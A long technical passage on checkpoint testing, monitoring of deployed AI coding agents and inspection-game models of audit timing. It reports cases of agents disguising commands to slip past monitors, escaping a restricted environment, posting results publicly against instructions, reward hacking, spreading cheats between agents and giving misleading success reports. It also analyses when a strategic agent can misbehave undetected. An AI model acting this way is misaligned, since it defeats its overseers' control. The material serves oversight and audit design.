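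$$T^* = \sqrt{(s+v)M}$$

If a silent fault occurs every ten days, a check takes 20 minutes and a save takes 30 seconds, the best interval between checks is about nine hours. At Llama 3's crash rate, the developer would still save a checkpoint every 14 minutes, so only about one in 40 would be verified.

Aupy and colleagues also calculate the best number of saves per check when the same schedule handles only silent faults. It is three if a check takes 100 seconds and a save takes six, and two if a check takes 300 seconds and a save takes 60. Extra saves help less than one might expect because the developer has to check unverified copies before returning to them.

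Hardware faults are easy to repair once found. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that flags suspicious weight updates and repeats the latest training step. It effectively limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Faults that a model learns are harder to catch this way, since each update may be computed correctly. Finding them requires tests of behaviour, which usually take far more compute than saving a checkpoint. It therefore makes sense to save checkpoints often, test them rarely, and use the earlier ones to find when a fault began if a test goes badly.

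### Searching backwards by halves

Suppose a model passed its last test, the developer has saved 64 checkpoints since then, and the 64th fails. If the fault persists once it appears, six more tests will find the first faulty checkpoint. The developer first tests number 32. If it fails, the fault began at or before 32, and if it passes, the fault began later. Each test halves the number of candidates. For a fault that began at checkpoint 41, the developer would test numbers 32, 48, 40, 44, 42 and 41. Searching *n* candidates takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* tests. Baherwani and colleagues used this method to find when abilities appeared in Pythia, where it takes about eight tests instead of 154. They assumed that an ability persists once it appears, and checked that this held in their data.

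The saved copies also change how often a developer should test. If training costs $500,000 a day, a full set of tests costs $50,000, and a fault that makes later training worthless begins every 50 days on average, a developer that keeps only tested copies should test every 2.2 days. Each fault then wipes out all the training done since the last test before it began, and tests and lost training together cost $44,700 a day. If the developer keeps 64 copies between tests, it loses only about half of that training on average. It should then test every 3.2 days, at a cost of $31,600 a day, not counting the cost of searching the copies for the fault.

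The search can be fairly cheap, because the developer only needs to repeat the test that failed. Suppose each test costs $5,000 and takes four hours, and training stops during the search. Running six tests one after another would cost $30,000, but it would also take a day and waste $500,000 of machine time. The developer could instead test seven evenly spaced copies at once, which cuts the 64 candidates to eight, and then test the seven copies still in doubt. This takes 14 tests but only eight hours, for a total of about $237,000 per fault, or $4,700 a day. Saving often and searching backwards is still cheaper than keeping only tested copies.

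If a fault comes and goes, the search can miss its first appearance. The search always ends at a failing checkpoint that comes right after a passing one, but the same change may also have happened earlier. Suppose a fault is present from checkpoint 10 to 20 and again from 50 onwards. The search tests checkpoint 32, which passes, so it skips the earlier checkpoints and ends at 50. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports experiments in which one round of training sharply increased misalignment and a later round partly or fully reversed it. After such a reversal, the final model may pass, in which case nobody would start a search.

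A fault can also persist after the test stops detecting it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training a misaligned GPT-4.1 model on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model then gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave many when its instructions presented the task as coding. Developers who relied on the standard test to find a safe checkpoint to restart from could choose this one. Testing each candidate in several contexts, including the one in which the model learned the fault, reduces this risk.

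Ordinary misses have a similar effect. Suppose each test finds the fault 80% of the time and gives no false alarms. On average, half of the tests in a search fall on faulty checkpoints, so each result is right 90% of the time, and a six-test search finds the right checkpoint with probability 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%. A miss makes the fault appear to start later than it did, so the developer restarts from a faulty checkpoint. Accepting a pass only after three clean tests raises the probability to 98% if the misses are independent. If the fault grows gradually, the search finds only the point where it crosses the test's threshold, so restarting from well before that point is safer.

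### The cost of going back

Restarting from a good checkpoint repairs a hardware error, but a model that learned a bad behavior from its training may learn it again. In Deng and colleagues' runs, the same training recipe led to hacking at different times, and changing the recipe could delay it. Giving the model easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse. When they used their simulator to choose the order of problems, training could continue 97% longer before hacking took over. The developer should therefore change the data or settings before restarting, and test more often around the point where the fault first appeared.

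Correcting the model with more training avoids losing the work, but as the GPT-4.1 example shows, it can hide a fault without removing it. Returning to an earlier checkpoint may also require the developer to undo what the faulty model did in the meantime, such as writing code or producing training data for other models. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model under OpenAI's guidelines. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, which limits how much work the developer may have to discard.

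### Tests of unfinished models

A checkpoint may fail a test of a dangerous ability only because it has not yet learned to follow instructions. Standard tests for agents require a model to hold a conversation and call tools in a set format, which pretrained models often cannot do. Training each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it costs more and changes the model being tested.

Qin and colleagues instead present the task as a document for the model to continue. They supply the first few steps of another model's work, without the solution, and give one hint if the model repeats itself or submits an empty answer. The results still depend on the setup. Changing the software that connects Qwen3.5-9B-Base to its tools raised its success rate from 21.85% to 32.95%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 7% of problems on an average attempt but 24% at least once in eight attempts. For a dangerous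 ability, the higher figure is the safer guide to what the model might do reliably after more training.

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that prompt formats, software settings and sampling methods can change reasoning scores. A developer who improves the test partway through a run should therefore retest an older checkpoint with the new version, to avoid mistaking the effect of the new test for a sudden gain in ability.

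### Use before the final test

Testing late is riskier once staff start using a checkpoint, because a fault can then do harm as well as waste computing time. The testing organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint. Apollo says testing at that stage could not have caught a 2026 incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

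The first internal use of a checkpoint should therefore trigger testing, whatever the compute schedule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would add another trigger by requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum waiting time. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems appear only in long tasks or among many agents. Training could continue during the wait, partly because a pause would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints.

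In the 100-day run above, a 10-day wait would limit staff on day 20 to a model trained with half the compute used so far, and on day 90 to one trained with 89% of it. The wait is therefore least restrictive towards the end of the run, when the models are usually most capable and thorough testing matters most.

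## Monitoring agents at work

A company can monitor a deployed agent in several ways, from a check that takes a fraction of a second before each command to a full set of tests after an update.

| Check | What the checker sees | Main cost | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | The user's requests and the action the agent proposes | A few tokens per action, and an interruption for each false alarm | None for the actions it blocks |
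| During a task | The latest steps | One model call or some of the user's time per check | Until the next check, usually minutes |
| After each task | The whole record of the task | One or more passes by a language model, and a person's time for each alarm | The rest of the task, plus the wait for a reviewer |
| Periodic sample | About 150 sessions in the running example | $500 | Five days on average, with audits every 10 days |
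| After an update | The new version's answers to a full set of tests | Staff, computing time and a later release | None if the tests come before release |

The fast checks catch problems sooner, but they cover less of the agent's work. A filter that checks one command at a time can stop an agent from deleting a database but can't detect that the agent has become more flattering over the past month.

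### Before each action

Claude Code used to ask users to approve risky commands, and they approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company made an automatic check the default instead. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command swapped into an approval request during a coding session. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

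They also became less careful during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The cost formulas for imperfect audits use a fixed detection probability, but here it fell as the number of checks grew.

Adding a person as a second check would have helped little. The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of them.

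According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those within the project without a check. For most other actions, a fast filter gives a one-word verdict and errs towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a language model reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

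The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. But it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

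Checks on single actions can also miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, it got around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. In another, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted its results publicly, against instructions, so a review at the end of the task would have come too late to prevent the posting.

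OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

### During a task

A monitor that follows a whole run still needs a rule for how often to check the agent. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested different intervals on 300 real software bugs. They first ran a coding agent without a monitor, and it fixed 145. They then ran it again with a monitor that read its latest steps and gave advice every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps.

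The agent fixed 23.87% of the bugs it had previously failed to fix when the monitor checked every three steps, and 14.19% when it checked every 15. At every interval, it again fixed at least 88.28% of those it had fixed before. Wang and colleagues sorted the bugs by a single attempt, so some of these results would probably have changed even without a monitor.

Checking every three steps instead of every 15 led to fixes for 15 more of the difficult bugs and took about 2.2 million extra tokens per additional fix. But nobody knows in advance which runs will fail, so a company with a fixed schedule has to check the healthy runs just as often. Including the healthy runs, each additional fix took about 3.6 million tokens.

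Cadence, the monitor that Wang and colleagues propose, adjusts the interval between checks during the run. It first checks after five steps. If the agent is doing reasonably well, the monitor gives advice and waits two steps longer before the next check, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is in serious trouble, the monitor discards the agent's next step, makes it try again and goes back to checking after five steps. In a healthy run, the checks come at steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45.

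The table shows the results for an agent that fixed 17% of the bugs without a monitor. The last two columns are for monitors that could discard steps.

| Schedule | Fixed, advice only | Fixed, bad steps discarded | Checks per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 33.3% | 45.7% | 12.5 | 1.18 million |
| Every 5 steps | 34.0% | 42.0% | 8.0 | 1.20 million |
| Every 7 steps | 26.3% | 33.3% | 5.1 | 1.03 million |
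| Adaptive | 35.0% | 42.3% | 5.9 | 1.03 million |

Being able to discard a bad step added at least seven percentage points on every schedule. Adaptive timing did about as well as checking every five steps, with a quarter fewer checks and 15% fewer tokens. Agents fixed slightly more bugs with the most frequent checks than with adaptive timing, but the difference could be due to chance.

The schedule needs tuning as well. When Wang and colleagues let the gap between checks grow by six steps instead of two after each good check, the share of fixed bugs fell from 42.3% to 34%. The monitor ran on a stronger model than the agent, so part of the gain came from better advice. For a more capable agent, GPT-5-mini, the adaptive monitor added only 4.7 percentage points and used about 30% more tokens.

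When a person does the checking, the main drawback is the time it takes. Zhou and colleagues based their model for placing confirmation points on what users did after finding a mistake. Users traced the mistake back to the step where it began and told the agent how to correct it, and the agent then redid everything from that point. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the confirmation points that minimise the expected total time.

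A simplified version shows what drives the answer. Suppose that all steps are alike, errors are rare, and the user checks every *n* steps. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, an error is about equally likely at any point in the interval. The user then inspects (*n* + 1)/2 steps on average to find it, and the agent redoes the same number. The extra time per step is

$$\frac{t_{\text{confirm}}}{n} + e\,(t_{\text{inspect}} + t_{\text{redo}})\,\frac{n+1}{2}$$

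and the best interval is

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\,t_{\text{confirm}}}{e\,(t_{\text{inspect}} + t_{\text{redo}})}}$$

This is the square-root rule applied to time instead of money. If a confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 20, the user should check about every three steps when 10% of steps go wrong, and about every six when 2% do. The correction takes the same time on any schedule, so it doesn't affect how often to check.

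In the experiment with 48 people, intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each intermediate check took 38% less time than a single check at the end, because the user had fewer steps to think about.

The average saving of 13.54% applies to agents that often fail. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a planted error, and the simulated agents had a success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step. With an agent that rarely makes mistakes, most users would go through the extra confirmations without any benefit.

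### After each task

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Its most powerful model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed 99.9% of these agents' traffic. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from custom or local setups. The monitor had access to everything the agents saw and did, including their written reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

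The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. It found no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

When a monitor reviews nearly every task, there is almost no gap between audits. A fault can still continue because no one has acted on the alarm yet, or because the monitor can't recognise it.

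How often to audit deployed agents depends on how often they misbehave. A 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions used a language model to grade them and a second model to challenge the most serious findings. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening or bypassing a check on its work without permission. In 1.8%, the agent gave a severely misleading account of its success. Almost half of the severe cases involving checks came from one user, whose detailed review rules gave agents more rules to break, so another company's rate could be very different. The graders could also miss things that an agent failed to do or mention.

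Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 sessions a day and 2% of them contain serious misbehaviour. If the monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 26 alarms a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes one person six and a half hours.

Even though this fits into an eight-hour day, a queue forms because alarms arrive irregularly. For a single reviewer, with random gaps between alarms and random review times, the average time from alarm to verdict is

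$$\frac{15 \text{ minutes}}{1 - \rho}$$

where ρ is the share of the day that the reviewer is busy. With 26 alarms a day, this is about 80 minutes. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.4%, there are about 30 alarms a day and the average time jumps to four hours. To reach a verdict within 30 minutes on average, the company would need enough reviewers that each is idle half the time.

A company can shorten the queue of alarms by raising the threshold for triggering one, but the monitor then misses more problems. It can also put the most serious alarms first, as OpenAI does. Some users already focus their attention in a similar way. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

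Misses by OpenAI's monitor are harder to measure. The monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, and more, but this is a weak test because employees report only what they notice. OpenAI also reviews each run several times with different models, including older ones, which helps only if the models miss different things.

Reviewers can measure how many bad sessions the monitor misses by reading sessions that it passed. In the example, it misses four a day, or about 0.4% of those it passes, so a reviewer would have to read around 730 passed sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting known misbehaviour takes less work. With 50 planted cases, the company could estimate an 80% detection rate to within about 11 percentage points, although planted cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

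### The slower checks that remain

Automatic review lets a company run periodic audits less often. In the running example, suppose a monitor reveals four out of five new faults within a day and the periodic audits can find the rest. The audits are then left with one new fault every 1,000 days instead of one every 200, so the best interval between audits grows from 10 days to about 22. The total daily cost falls from $100 to about $53, not counting the cost of the monitor.

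The monitor is therefore worth up to $47 a day, or about five cents for each of 1,000 daily sessions. That might cover a cheap language model but won't cover a person spending six and a half hours a day reading alarms. Reading every alarm makes sense only when a single session can do serious damage.

Audits after an update are slower still, and they can miss problems even when a company runs many. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Before the release, the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because the other results were positive.

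OpenAI began the release on April 24, 2025. By April 27, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

Anthropic took much longer to find the faults that affected its models that summer. The first bug began affecting Claude Sonnet 4 on August 5, and the company opened an incident about four weeks later. Detailed reports from users helped to identify the bugs, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three overlapping bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. At the worst hour, on August 31, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet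 4. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

The table adds the three Claude Code faults from 2026.

| Fault | Began | What revealed it | Fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | Early usage and feedback | April 29 | 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | User reports | September 4 | 30 days |
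| Corrupted Claude output | August 25, 2025 | User reports | September 2 | 8 days |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning setting | March 4, 2026 | User complaints | April 7 | 34 days |
| Claude Code's memory bug | March 26, 2026 | User reports | April 10 | 15 days |
| Claude Code's shorter answers | April 16, 2026 | Broader tests during an investigation | April 20 | 4 days |

Running the same tests more often would probably have done little to catch most of these faults, because those tests had already missed them. Two unrelated experiments also hid the memory bug from staff at Anthropic, who took over a week to find the cause. The table overstates how often tests fail, because companies rarely publish accounts of faults they caught before release.

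Both companies have since changed what they test. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over behavioural problems even when the numbers looked good. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and plans to release risky changes gradually.

A gradual release limits the damage from a faulty update only if the company learns enough from the first users. Suppose a company needs 100 complaints to recognise a fault. If it gives the update to 5% of users, the fault does a twentieth of the damage each day, but the complaints take 20 times as long to arrive, so the total damage is the same. The company gains if it watches the first group more closely than it could watch everyone.

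### Faults that spread between agents

The formula for dividing a budget among several agents treats their faults as independent. This assumption can fail when agents read one another's work, even if nobody updates the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade.

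In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submitted work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an automatic check misses one cheat, more cheating may therefore follow, because other agents can treat the "accepted" label as permission.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents that saw it from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

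Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. No work carried an "accepted" label. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. All the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and a network of Claude Opus 5.5 agents might have behaved quite differently.

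As a fault spreads among agents, it becomes easier to find but does more harm before an auditor finds it. If one of 256 agents is cheating, an auditor who reads the work of eight random agents has a 3% chance of finding it. The chance of finding at least one cheater rises to 61% when 11% of agents cheat, and to 94% when 30% do. Because the damage grows faster as the fault spreads, the company should audit more often than the average daily damage would suggest.

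After finding one cheater, the auditor should next check the agents that could see its work, rather than continue in a fixed order. In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The company also has to warn the other agents quickly. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning, 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 cheated after two. A warning was much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. In that case 82% of agents cheated anyway, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

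Restarting agents that have seen an accepted cheat may also reduce cheating. Of these agents, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

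## Inspection games: an agent that anticipates audits

The formulas for audit intervals don't work if an agent misbehaves only when an audit seems unlikely. Mathematicians study this situation as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector and the inspected party each plan around what the other will do. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) traces the first serious work to the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of how to verify treaties.

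### The basic game

In each period, such as a day or one long task, the agent either follows its rules or violates them. A violation is a fault that the agent chooses. The auditor decides whether to audit without seeing the agent's choice. An audit always finds any violation in the same period and prevents the whole loss.

| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | Agent loses *f*, auditor pays *c* | Agent gains *b*, auditor loses *L* |
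| Agent complies | Agent gets nothing, auditor pays *c* | Neither gains or loses |

Suppose *b* = 1, *f* = 4, *c* = $500 and *L* = $10,000, the damage from five days of a fault in the running example. The agent's payoffs, *b* and *f*, have no natural unit, and only their ratio matters.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the agent always complies, the auditor saves money by not auditing. The agent then gains by violating, so audits become worthwhile again and the agent returns to complying. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, and neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

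If the auditor audits with probability *p*, a violation earns the agent (1 − *p*)*b* − *pf* on average, and compliance earns nothing. The two are equal when

$$p^* = \frac{b}{b+f}$$

This is 1/5, or 20%. Now let *v* be the probability of a violation. An audit costs *c*, and going without one costs *vL* on average. The auditor is indifferent when

$$v^* = \frac{c}{L}$$

This is 500/10,000, or 5%. The auditor's costs then average $500 a period, with $100 for audits and $400 for the undetected violations that occur in 4% of periods.

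If an audit finds a violation only with probability *q*, the deterring rate rises to *b*/(*q*(*b* + *f*)), which is 25% when *q* is 0.8. When *q* is below 0.2, even an audit in every period would not deter the agent. False alarms also weaken deterrence if they carry the same penalty, because the agent can then be penalized even when it complies. With *q* = 0.8 and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the deterring rate is 26%.

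### The penalty paradox

Harsher penalties don't reduce the violation rate in this equilibrium, because that rate depends only on the auditor's costs. Suppose the penalty rises from 4 to 19. The agent would at first stop violating, and audits would find nothing. The auditor would then audit less often until violating became worthwhile again, at an audit rate of 5%. The violation rate would return to 5%, and more of those violations would go uncaught.

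*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) states the general principle that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. A bonus for auditors who catch violations should therefore reduce violations without making audits more frequent. In the example, doubling *L* to $20,000 would halve the violation rate to 2.5% and leave the audit rate at 20%.

The paradox disappears if the auditor keeps the fine. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on public transport, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. A higher fine reduces dodging because it gives the transport company more reason to check. The model also predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of the checks. In Munich in 1997, the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests this is partly because regular dodgers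 recognise the inspectors.

People in laboratory experiments only partly follow the theory. In Rauhut and Junker's *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), 196 people played 30 rounds of a game about theft. A thief gained 5 points. An inspector could spend 5 points to check a possible thief and earned 10 for catching one. The penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Both fell, but theft fell more. Inspectors checked more often than predicted when the penalty was high and less often when it was low. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter people because people are not perfectly strategic.

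*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One player in each group could take money meant for charity, knowing the penalty but not the chance of detection. When a person had chosen the penalty, enforcers paid for more detection at higher penalties, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. The experiment does not test the equilibrium directly, because enforcers earned nothing from catching anyone.

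The would-be takers did not anticipate this. About a third expected more detection at higher penalties and a third expected less, so their average estimate barely changed. They still took less often when the penalty was higher. An auditor who wants a higher audit rate to deter should therefore announce it, since people seem unable to infer the rate from the penalty.

### What commitment changes

An auditor has commitment if the agent believes it will follow the audit policy it announces. In the example, if the auditor announces a rate just above 20%, the agent does best by complying, and the cost falls from $500 a period to about $100. With commitment, larger penalties help because the auditor can deter the agent with fewer audits.

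| Penalty, *f* | Deterring audit rate | Violation rate without commitment | Cost per period without commitment | Cost per period with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | $500 | $250 |
| 4 | 20% | 5% | $500 | $100 |
| 19 | 5% | 5% | $500 | $25 |

Avenhaus calls this arrangement inspector leadership and shows that it also works when audits raise false alarms. In that case, full compliance is not an equilibrium unless the inspector announces its strategy in advance. An inspector that does so can choose how readily to raise an alarm, and does best with the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters violations.

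A commitment to audit is hard to keep because the auditor must keep paying for audits that find nothing. After a year of clean results, a manager looking for savings will see the audits as an obvious thing to cut. A company can protect the policy by choosing the periods to audit with a random number generator and having someone outside the team confirm that the audits took place.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an authority that can audit claims made by many people, such as applications for benefits or credit. (The "agents" in the title are these people.) The authority commits to how often it will audit each kind of claim and announces these rates to the applicants. When several responses are equally good for the applicants, the model assumes they choose the one that is worst for the authority.

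In one of their examples, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. A false claim costs the applicant 4 if an audit finds it, and each audit costs 1. Everyone claims the higher payment if the authority audits fewer than 25% of the high claims, and everyone tells the truth if it audits more. The authority's payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.88 at that threshold.

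Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the authority worse off. If the penalty doubles, the authority can halve its audits without changing any applicant's incentives.

A similar jump makes auditing too little far more expensive than auditing too much in the basic game. At an audit rate of 19%, the agent would violate in every period, at a cost of $8,195 a period. At 21% the cost is $105, and at 40% it is $200. Unlike with the square-root rule, an auditor who is unsure of *b* and *f* should therefore aim well above the estimated threshold. If *f* could be anything from 1 to 19, auditing just over half of all periods would deter the agent in every case for about $250 a period.

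The same reasoning could apply to AI agents' reports about their own work. If a coding agent earns more reward for reporting that it finished a task than for admitting that it could not, the auditor should check its reports of success.

### A limited number of audits

An auditor with a fixed budget has to decide when to audit. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a fixed period or a series of events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests.

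A small version of the game shows how the solution works. The auditor has one audit for *n* periods, and the audit detects a violation only if both occur in the same period. The agent can violate once and can see when the audit takes place. The auditor wants to minimize the agent's expected gain.

If only one period is left, the auditor audits and the agent complies. With two periods left, an early audit leaves the second period free for a violation worth *b*. Let *p* be the chance of an audit in the first period. Violating at once earns the agent *b* − *p*(*b* + *f*) on average, and waiting earns *pb*. These are equal when *p* = *b*/(2*b* + *f*), or 1/6 in the example. Working backwards in the same way from longer horizons gives the chance of an audit in the first of *n* remaining periods:

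$$p_n = \frac{b}{nb+f}$$

With ten periods left, this is 1/14. The agent's expected gain is 9/14, or 0.64, so a single visible audit protects ten periods poorly.

Michael Maschler added commitment by the inspector to games of this kind in 1966. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows for a more general version that the committed inspector uses the same random schedule as before, but the other side now obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain and has no reason to obey once they run out. In the small example with ten periods, the audit has a 64% chance of coming before the last period, which leaves the agent free to violate in the periods that remain.

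Hiding the audits helps considerably. If the agent can't tell whether the audit has happened, one audit on a random day out of five has a 20% chance of catching a violation on any given day, which is just enough to deter it. If the agent could see the audit, there would be a 44% chance of a violation over the same five days. Over ten days, two hidden audits are enough. A company should avoid revealing that it has used up its audit budget for the month.

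### One hidden audit in continuous time

Some violations, such as an agent secretly copying data every day, continue until an audit finds them. In Diamond's 1982 model of this case, an audit is certain at the end of a period, and the auditor can add one hidden audit at any earlier time. The agent chooses when to start the violation and wants it to last as long as possible.

A fixed audit at the midpoint limits the violation to half the period. The agent can start at once and continue until the midpoint, or start just after it and continue until the end. An auditor who picks the date at random can make the expected violation shorter.

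Let the period run from 0 to 1. Write *h*(*s*) for the probability density of an audit at time *s*, *H*(*t*) for the chance that it has happened by time *t*, and *z* for the latest possible date. A violation that starts at *t* lasts until the hidden audit if that is still to come, and otherwise until the end. Its expected length is

$$D(t) = \int_t^z (s-t)\,h(s)\,ds + (1-t)\,H(t)$$

The auditor wants this to be the same for every starting time up to *z*, so that the agent can't gain by choosing well. The slope is

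$$D'(t) = (1-t)\,h(t) - 1$$

The −1 is the time the agent loses by waiting. The other term is the chance that the audit passes in the meantime, multiplied by the rest of the period, which would then be free. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$h(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

The density has to add up to 1, so −ln(1 − *z*) = 1 and *z* = 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. A violation that starts at time 0 lasts until the hidden audit, whose average date is

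$$\int_0^z \frac{s}{1-s}\,ds = -z - \ln(1-z) = \frac{1}{e}$$

The worst expected delay is therefore about 37% of the period, compared with 50% for the fixed midpoint. An agent that starts later than *z* gets an even shorter expected delay. In a 30-day period, the hidden audit falls within the first 19 days, and the worst expected delay is 11 days instead of 15. To choose the date, the auditor can draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and audit at time 1 − *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>, which is day 12 of the 30 if *u* is 0.5.

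This protection comes with a longer average delay when faults arise by chance. For a fault equally likely to start at any time in the 30 days, the average delay is 9 days with Diamond's schedule and 7.5 days with the midpoint audit.

In equilibrium, the agent starts violating at time 0 with probability 1/*e* and otherwise picks a random time before *z*. Violations are therefore especially likely right after the audit that ended the previous period.

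The advantage of random audit times depends on the agent not noticing the audit. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes on-site inspections, which the inspected party can see, from remote surveillance, which it may not notice. An agent that sees the audit can wait for it and start misbehaving straight afterwards. If the audit comes at time *s* on average in a period of length 1, starting at once gives the agent *s* of undetected time on average, and waiting gives it 1 − *s*. One of these is always at least half the period.

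The delay also determines how large a penalty must be to deter the agent. Suppose the agent gains the same amount each day until an audit catches it, and then receives a fixed penalty. If the only audit is at the end of 30 days, the penalty must exceed 30 days' gains. Adding a visible audit at the midpoint reduces this to 15 days' gains, and adding a hidden one on Diamond's schedule instead reduces it to 11.

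*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extends Diamond's model to hidden audits that make mistakes, but keeps the audit at the end of the period perfect. After a false alarm, the agent knows that the hidden audit is over, so it starts a violation immediately. If there are no false alarms, the worst expected delay is *e*<sup>−*q*</sup> times the period. The table applies the paper's formulas to a 30-day period.

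| Detection probability, *q* | Chance of a false alarm | Latest date of the hidden audit | Worst expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Day 19 | 11.0 days |
| 0.8 | 0 | Day 16.5 | 13.5 days |
| 0.8 | 5% | Day 16.8 | 13.6 days |
| 0.5 | 0 | Day 11.8 | 18.2 days |

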